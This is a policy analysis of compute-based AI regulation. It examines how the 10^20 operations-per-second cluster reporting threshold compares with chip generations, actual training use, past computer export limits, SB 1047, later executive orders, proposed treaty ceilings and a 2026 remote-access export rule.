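Epoch AI predicted the size of Colossus 2 well. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the site would have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI's forecasts for sites at an earlier stage are less dependable. In October 2026, it cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100 equivalents to 2.3 million.

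### What it takes to reach 10^20

The next table shows what an owner needs to reach 10^20 operations per second in dense 8-bit arithmetic. The B200 and B300 are Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. The power figures include servers and networking but exclude cooling, and the cost figures include the building.

| Chip | Number of chips | Power (megawatts) | Cost ($ billion) |
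|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50,500 | 74 | 2.8 |
| B200 | 20,000 | 42 | 1.6 |
| B300 | 20,000 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Rubin | about 5,700 | about 20 | about 0.75 |

The first three rows are scaled up or down from real sites in the data that Globaia republishes. The B200 row needed almost no scaling because CoreWeave's Norwegian site, with 20,096 of these chips, is half a percent above the threshold. Epoch AI assumes the faster B200s that Nvidia sells in its GB200 systems. An owner of the slower version would need about 22,200 chips to reach the threshold.

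In 16-bit arithmetic, the figures for the H100 and Blackwell double. To reach the threshold, an owner would need 101,000 H100s, 148 megawatts and $5.6 billion, or 40,000 B200s, 84 megawatts and $3.2 billion. In either format, Blackwell reduced the power and the estimated cost by more than 40%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Blackwell has largely displaced the H100 and H200, so the Blackwell figures would usually apply to a company building a new cluster in 2026.

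Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt for every kind of chip and every opening date, so the cost column only restates the power column in dollars and does not reflect changes in chip prices. For the H100, Pilz and colleagues independently estimated that the hardware for 200,000 chips at Colossus 1 cost $7 billion, which comes to $1.8 billion for 50,500 chips. Epoch AI's model gives $1.9 billion for the same equipment and adds almost $1 billion for the building, land and power supply.

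The Rubin row is a rough inference from Epoch AI's revised projection for Cedar Rapids, which has 197,000 Rubin chips and 202,000 B300s. Subtracting the B300s' share implies that each Rubin chip is worth about 8.8 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. The power figure is even less certain. Epoch AI's revision replaced about 129,000 Rubin chips with the B300s but left the site's power unchanged, which suggests about 3.5 kilowatts per Rubin chip if the original plan contained only Rubin chips. The true power figure could easily be a third higher or lower.

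Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic lowers the requirement further. At dense 4-bit rates, 10,000 of the faster B200s reach 10^20 operations per second, drawing about 21 megawatts and costing about $0.8 billion. At each chip's highest dense rate, the number required fell from 50,500 H100s to 10,000 B200s. Faster hardware accounts for a factor of 2.5 in that drop, and the shorter number format for a factor of two.

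The first of these factors makes a cluster better at training, but the second may not. According to Epoch AI, most training runs for leading models use 8-bit floating-point numbers without sparsity, while 4-bit integers are more likely to be used for inference. An 8-bit count is therefore the best measure of training capacity in 2026. Counting 4-bit operations would add many sites to the register because of their capacity to serve a lot of users.

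### Whether a large site still means a large training run

Most AI computing capacity isn't used for training the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, enough for around 200 clusters at the threshold, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI used 10–15% of the capacity in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

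Much of the rest serves other purposes. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Outside analysts thought that about half of Meta's went to recommender systems in mid-2025, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Google and Meta are among the companies with the most sites above the threshold, so a report from either would be weak evidence of a large training run.

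Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counts research, training and inference together in the leading developers' share of the world's computing capacity. The share of that capacity used to train new leading models must be well below half, but these figures don't show how far below.

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference harder to draw. In this stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, and the developer scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to favor what worked. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, although its purpose is training. Chips doing this work exchange much less data than chips in pre-training, so a developer can spread it over several sites, including some below the threshold. A site that appears to be serving a finished model could therefore be helping to train a new one.

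A site can also change purpose without any visible change in its hardware. Anthropic's deal, worth up to $15 billion a year, covers Colossus 1, where xAI had trained Grok 3, and part of Colossus 2. A one-time cluster report would have listed the same owner, location and computing power before and after the deal. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that an owner may divide a data center among several users or run many jobs there at once.

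The largest known training run is much smaller than the largest sites would allow. Epoch AI estimates that this run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. All of Colossus 2 could perform that many in ten days at 40% utilization with 16-bit arithmetic. Companies have probably trained larger models since, because the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers now disclose little about that computing power, which probably explains part of the gap between known training runs and what the sites could support.

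Some recent models were trained with less computation than the model threshold, even though their developers had access to very large clusters. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's model data, lists Cursor's Composer 2.5 at about 4 × 10^25 operations. A cluster at the cluster threshold could perform that many in 12 days, and all of Colossus 2, which Cursor also uses, could do so in 19 hours. This is one estimate, copied by a third party, and Cursor may have only a small part of the site. Still, it suggests that a cluster's size is a poor guide to how much computation goes into any particular model trained on it.

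The original reason for the cluster report still holds, because a site that serves a chatbot today could train a model next month if its network is fast enough. But while an official in 2024 could reasonably have guessed that a new cluster above 10^20 operations per second was for training a leading model, by 2026 that guess would often have been wrong, and the official would have needed to ask what the cluster was for.

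### Whether a fixed threshold becomes obsolete

The threshold no longer identifies only the leading AI companies. In late 2024, a company above it had one of the largest AI sites in the world. By November 2026, a cluster at 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If the aim was to identify the few companies at the front of AI development, a fixed threshold was bound to fail within a couple of years without the regular updates the order called for.

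Pilz and colleagues had a similar problem deciding which systems to study. Because hardware improves so quickly, they set a moving cutoff at 1% of the leading system's performance at the time. A cluster at the reporting threshold would still easily qualify in late 2026. If the largest site keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, such a cluster will fall below 1% of it around mid-2028.

However, raising the reporting threshold in step with the largest site would have had odd results. When Biden signed the order, the largest known site had at most 42% of the threshold performance in 16-bit arithmetic. Keeping that proportion would have raised the threshold to about 3.5 × 10^21 operations per second by November 2026, and no site would have reached it. Using the proportion from the end of 2024 instead would have raised it to about 1.2 × 10^21, which only Colossus 2 exceeded. OpenAI's Stargate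 site in Abilene, the second largest, would have been exempt although it could perform 10^26 operations in under three days.

The argument for a fixed threshold rests on what a cluster can do. If a model trained with 10^26 operations could help someone build a biological weapon, it doesn't become safer because another company has a larger data center. It may well be more capable than a model of the same size from 2023, because training methods have improved. On this view, the government most needs to know about a rise from two sites to 28, and raising the threshold would hide it.

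This argument holds only if training a model with 10^26 operations is still worrying. Once many companies have trained models of that size and some have released the weights, one more such model adds little risk. The right response would then be to raise the model and cluster thresholds together, so that a cluster at the threshold would still take about a month to train a model at the threshold. Evidence about what the models can do would have to justify the change, because growth in hardware shows only that more companies can train them.

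There is a stronger case for keeping the threshold fixed than for raising it, because BIS wanted to find companies with the hardware to develop dual-use foundation models, and a cluster at 10^20 was as able to train one in 2026 as in 2023. The extra reports would have cost little for the handful of companies filing them, which spend billions of dollars on each site. A list in which most sites were serving users would have been less informative, but asking owners how they used their clusters, as MIRI had proposed, would have helped more with that than raising the threshold.

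Cheaper hardware also strengthened the older criticism that the threshold was too high. A cluster of 16,200 H100s can perform 10^26 8-bit operations in 90 days at 40% utilization. It needs 24 megawatts and costs an estimated $0.9 billion. With the faster B200s, the same run takes 6,400 chips, 13 megawatts and an estimated $0.5 billion. Both clusters are well below the threshold, and many more companies could afford the second.

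Sites of this kind already exist outside the group of seven companies. Epoch AI estimates that the Australian company Firmus began operating a site in Melbourne with 18,400 Blackwell chips in August 2026. The site's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is 9.2 × 10^19 operations per second, 8% below the threshold. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in 31 days.

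## How other cluster thresholds were set and kept up to date

The US government had regulated computers by their speed for decades before the 2023 order. Exporters needed a license to sell a fast computer to China or Russia, and officials had to keep deciding what speed should require one. More recent rules and proposals have also based thresholds on physical volume, comparison with the best existing AI models, and electrical power.

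### Export limits on computers

The export limits were set in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. As with the cluster threshold, an exporter could calculate the figure from the hardware's specifications. In the early 1990s, the government classed any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. By January 2002, it had revised the limits seven times and raised them nearly a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO (then called the General Accounting Office).

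The table shows most of the increases for civilian buyers in "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers had a lower limit until August 2000.

| Date | Limit without a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures up to August 2000 come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), and the January 2001 figure comes from the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002).

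Officials set these export limits based on what the industry was about to sell. In August 2000, they expected eight-processor computers with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000 because they thought nobody could control a mass-market product. That is a good reason to raise an export limit, which achieves little if buyers can get the same machine elsewhere. It doesn't apply to a reporting requirement, because owners can still report their clusters even when they become common.

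The forecasts came from companies that wanted higher limits. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from an industry coalition. The President's report to Congress named ten manufacturers that were expected to sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors soon. When GAO contacted the ten, only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials said they had not studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally.

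The government set the limit by the market, which Congress had tried to prevent. A November 1997 law required the President to justify each increase by reporting on foreign availability, every potential military use of the newly exempt computers, and the effect on national security. GAO found that the August 2000 justification covered only 22 of the 172 military applications that a government-sponsored study had listed for computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase opened to civilian buyers.

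### Clusters and the change of unit

GAO's main criticism in 2000 was that the limits applied to individual machines, so a buyer could import many slower computers without a license and link them together. Clusters built from ordinary parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defined high performance computers more broadly than the export rules did, counting a cluster of workstations as a high performance computer.

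GAO called the controls ineffective, which was probably too strong. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told its auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build. In October 2001, a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster didn't provide the same capabilities as a single high performance computer. GAO itself objected in 2002 that higher limits would give countries of concern computers they had struggled to build on their own, which would mean the old limits had kept some computing power from them.

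The 2023 order avoided this problem, at least within a single data center, by adding up all the machines on a fast network.

MTOPS was also a poor measure of speed. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory. A group of officials, industry representatives and academics found in December 1997 that delivered performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two. The order created a larger discrepancy, a factor of four for an H100 and eight for a B200, because it didn't specify a number format or exclude sparsity.

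In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops (WT), and the United States followed in 2006. The new unit counts trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second, weighted by 0.9 for vector processors, a type used in scientific supercomputers, and by 0.3 for non-vector processors. The first limit was 0.75 WT, or 2.5 trillion operations per second on non-vector processors.

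The 2006 limit specified the number format, which avoided an ambiguity that the cluster threshold later had, but the limit still became outdated. A single H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or about 20 WT at the lower weighting, which is 27 times the 2006 limit for a whole computer.

### A speed within a volume

In October 2022, the Commerce Department defined "supercomputer" for its new export controls on China as a system that could reach 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about 1,180 cubic meters, enough for 400 server racks of the size Commerce gave as an example. Exporters needed a license for many chips and components if they knew the items would go into such a machine in China.

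About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. The same chips perform 1.5 × 10^18 dense 16-bit operations per second, which is 1.5% of the 10^20 threshold.

Like the networking and location conditions in the 2023 order, the volume condition distinguished one large machine from all the computers a company owned. An inspector can measure a room without deciding whether two buildings are one "datacenter". But an owner could escape the definition by spreading the racks out, since the volume includes the empty space between them.

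Defining a cluster by a fixed volume of space wouldn't have worked for the 2023 threshold. If each rack holds four eight-chip servers, 400 racks hold 12,800 H100s, with a peak of 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second in dense 8-bit arithmetic, a quarter of the threshold. Nvidia's later GB200 racks hold 72 chips each, so 400 of them reach 1.4 × 10^20. The same definition would have covered no clusters in 2023 but some in 2025, only because Nvidia had packed its chips more tightly.

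### California's Senate Bill 1047

California's legislature copied the order's figures into Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. The bill defined a computing cluster as machines with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. The definition covered only clusters that "can be used for training artificial intelligence".

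The bill's words "at least" corrected the order's odd reference to a cluster at exactly 10^20, and "can be used" made clear that the threshold applied to a cluster's capacity rather than its actual use. The bill did not require a cluster to be in a single data center and, like the order, did not specify a number format for the operations.

The duty also differed, because operators would have had to check customers rather than register their clusters. The checks applied to any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. They covered the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and whether the customer intended to train such a model. Operators would have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the state attorney general on request, and be able to shut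 down the customer's machines promptly.

The bill would have filled a gap in the federal cluster report, which didn't cover customers. But like the order's test for foreign cloud customers, it left out clusters below the threshold, even though a customer could still train a 10^26-operation model on one in a few months.

The bill also required a state agency to update the model thresholds by 2027 and every year after that, but left the cluster figure in the statute. The model thresholds could easily have changed while the cluster figure stayed the same. If the agency had raised the model threshold to 10^27 operations, a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second would have needed 289 days at 40% utilization to reach it.

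### A definition without a number

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, on 14 January 2025, six days before President Trump revoked the 2023 order. The new order directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for a "frontier AI data center". It defined this, without giving a figure, as a data center that could develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art at the time, in either performance or the computing power used to develop it.

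This definition can't become outdated the way 10^20 did. As models improve, the data center must also improve to meet the definition, so nobody has to amend the order.

The drawback is that an owner can't tell whether a particular cluster qualifies. The largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 145 days to match it in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, and the order doesn't define a reasonable time. If a company has secretly trained a model with ten times as many operations, the same cluster would need four years to match that run, so whether the cluster qualifies depends on information that competitors keep to themselves.

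This uncertainty did little harm in an order about leasing land, because applicants could discuss their plans with officials before signing anything. It would be much more serious in a reporting rule under which people could go to prison for willfully refusing to comply.

Two of the order's other definitions would have improved the cluster threshold. The order defined a data center as a facility of "one or more" structures, so several buildings on one campus could count together. It defined an AI data center as one used mainly for "developing or operating AI", which clearly included sites that serve finished models.

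President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on 23 July 2025 with an order to speed up permits for data centers. The new order defined a data center project as a facility needing more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI.

### Ceilings in proposed international agreements

Some researchers have proposed treaties that would restrict the largest AI systems, and several would set a legal limit on cluster speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, three of which specify a speed or an equivalent number of chips. The H100 counts in the table are based on dense 16-bit arithmetic.

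| Proposal | License or monitoring above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre | 10^18 (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 (101,000 H100s) |
| Andrea Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 (100 H100s) | 10^19 (10,100 H100s) |
| Aaron Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No speed given |

Aguirre's proposal would ban clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, which the 2023 order only required owners to report. Owners would need a license starting at 10^18 operations per second, a hundredth of that speed.

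The proposals from Aguirre and from Miotti's group would also both require a license to train a model with more than 10^25 operations and prohibit training with more than 10^27. At 40% utilization, a cluster at Aguirre's ceiling would take 289 days to reach 10^27 operations, and one at Miotti's would take almost eight years. Inspectors would have that long to catch an owner who secretly began a prohibited run on a legal cluster. By the same calculation, a cluster at the 2023 order's cluster threshold would reach the order's model threshold in 29 days, although the order didn't prohibit anything.

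Scher's group sets a far lower limit on training of 10^24 operations, with monitoring from 10^22. Sixteen H100s, the group's hardware threshold, would reach the monitoring level in 18 days and the limit in five years. The hardware threshold is consistent with the training limit, though it looks extremely strict next to 10^20 operations per second.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that these limits will have to fall over time. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, so a fixed limit covers less of the danger. The export limits rose instead, because officials were adjusting them to keep up with faster hardware. For the reason Koopmanschap and Barten give, a government that wants to find every owner capable of training a dangerous model may need to lower the cluster threshold even as more clusters exceed it.

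Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure is based on one analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it.

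If the figure is about right, outsiders could check whether clusters stay under Aguirre's ceiling and perhaps Miotti's, but they couldn't reliably find clusters just large enough to need a license under either proposal. Governments would have to track chips from the factory to find those. A cluster at the 10^20 threshold is about ten times the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, so BIS could have used satellite images to look for owners who hadn't reported.

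### The November 2026 chip rule

On 19 November 2026, a new export rule on remote access to AI chips took effect. Chinese companies had been using chips they could not legally import by renting them in other countries. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

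Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). BIS introduced this measure in its export rules in October 2023. A chip's TPP is its dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, whether the calculation uses its 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or its 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. About 760 H100s reach the limit, as do 300 of the faster B200s.

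TPP, a unit BIS already had when it wrote its 2024 proposal, solves the number-format problem that the proposal left open. A cluster threshold of 1.6 billion TPP would have meant about 101,000 H100s in any format, and the 4-bit speeds that Oracle advertised would have made no difference.

The new limit is far below the cluster threshold. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the agency's concern as access to enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. A low limit fits that concern because running a finished model takes much less hardware than training a new one in a month.

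The rule applies to the computing power that certain customers receive, regardless of the data center's size. A site with 100,000 H100s stays below the limit if it rents 500 of them to Chinese companies, while a site with 1,000 exceeds it if it rents all of them to such companies. The 2023 order's test for foreign cloud customers did not depend on the customer's share of the cluster.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined, for example when ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site. Wiley Rein describes the limit as applying to power supplied "to an entity", which suggests that each customer counts separately. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the rest, which suggests a combined total. The firm expects the threshold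 and the method of aggregation to be important subjects in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The rule also combines "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their work as a unified whole. This test is better than the one in BIS's 2024 proposal because it depends on how the sites work together. Under the proposal, a single fast cable might have been enough to combine two distant sites. However, an outsider could check the speed of a cable more easily than how sites work together.

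Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The DayOne site in Johor, with an estimated 280,000 H100 equivalents, is about 370 times the new limit. If even 0.3% of its capacity served Chinese companies, further chip deliveries would need a license for that reason too.

### Revising the threshold on a schedule

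The simplest way to keep the 10^20 threshold up to date would have been to review it every year. The order already called for regular updates, but set no dates and gave no criterion for choosing a new figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for models, also allows updates without specifying a formula.

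A date alone wouldn't have helped much. The export limits rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years, or about 2.4-fold a year. If officials had raised the cluster threshold at that rate from October 2023, it would have reached 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second by November 2026. Only Colossus 2 would have exceeded that in 16-bit arithmetic.

A better criterion would be the time a cluster needs to train a model that reaches the model threshold, because it does not require a forecast of what the industry will sell next year. Setting that time at one month would keep the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second until the model threshold changed, while setting it at three months would lower the cluster threshold to about 3 × 10^19.

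Annual reviews would still have been useful for the rest of the definition, because the number formats in use, common network speeds and the distance between connected buildings all changed faster than the reason for choosing 10^20. Congress could also have asked GAO to check the government's reasons for each change, as it did for the export limits. GAO's criticism didn't stop the government from raising those limits, but it showed that the government had relied on industry forecasts instead of analysis.

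### Using a share of the largest system

A threshold could instead rise automatically with the largest cluster. The experts GAO consulted in 2000 suggested a similar rule that would require licenses for computers fast enough to join the public list of the world's 500 fastest. Supporters thought this would prevent sudden changes when one or two new chips came out.

Owners of AI clusters have no such list. The leading sites don't take part in a common speed test, and outside estimates can change by almost half within a week, as Epoch AI's did for Huawei's site in Wuhu. A company could also gain or lose a legal duty because a competitor opened a new building. Even Epoch AI replaced the moving 1% cutoff in its database of clusters with a fixed 1,000 H100 equivalents for systems built after 2024.

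A relative limit works better when the company has both numbers it needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, lets exporters apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must show that the total TPP it sends there will not exceed 50% of what goes to US customers. A chip maker can get both figures from its own sales records, but a cluster owner would need its rivals' equipment lists, which it doesn't have.

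A fixed rank would be steadier than a share of the largest site. If the reporting rule had covered the 25 largest US sites, its threshold would have been well below 10^20 at the end of 2024, when only six known US sites reached that level even in 8-bit arithmetic. By June 2026, 24 known sites exceeded 10^20 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold would have risen to near that level. The rule would therefore have started with a lower threshold, as critics of the actual rule wanted. But BIS couldn't have started with such a rule, because it would have needed a register of smaller clusters to work out the ranking.

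### Using electrical power or chip counts

Power and chip counts are easier to check than operations per second. The next table shows how fast a cluster could become without exceeding a fixed limit on either one. Each limit equals the power or chip count of an H100 cluster at the threshold, and speeds are in multiples of 10^20 operations per second in dense 8-bit arithmetic. Power includes servers and networking but excludes cooling.

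| Fixed limit | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 megawatts | 1.0 | 1.8 | about 3.7 |
| 50,500 chips | 1.0 | 2.5 | about 8.8 |

A power threshold is useful because permits, utility records and satellite images all provide evidence of how much power a site can use. The 100-megawatt figure in Trump's permitting order also happens to be close to the 84 megawatts, before cooling, that a cluster of Blackwell chips needs to reach 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

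But power use is a poor guide to who can train a model. A cluster of B200s that draws 13 megawatts can perform 10^26 8-bit operations in 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and most of them may have few AI chips. Ansari says that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often relying on it would cause false alarms. A power threshold would therefore need a second condition about AI chips, which would again require asking the owner.

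Chip counts go out of date even faster. In 2000, a Commerce Department advisory committee considered basing the export limits on the number of processors. It thought this would be simpler than using MTOPS, but found that the industry didn't agree on what a processor was. The same question applies to the B200, which has two large pieces of silicon in one package. Counting H100 equivalents avoids the question, but it measures a cluster's speed rather than its number of chips.

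A chip count is more useful in owners' reports than as the threshold. With the list of chips that MIRI wanted from each owner, BIS could also have estimated a cluster's power use and compared it with the site's electricity permit to check whether the owner had left anything out.
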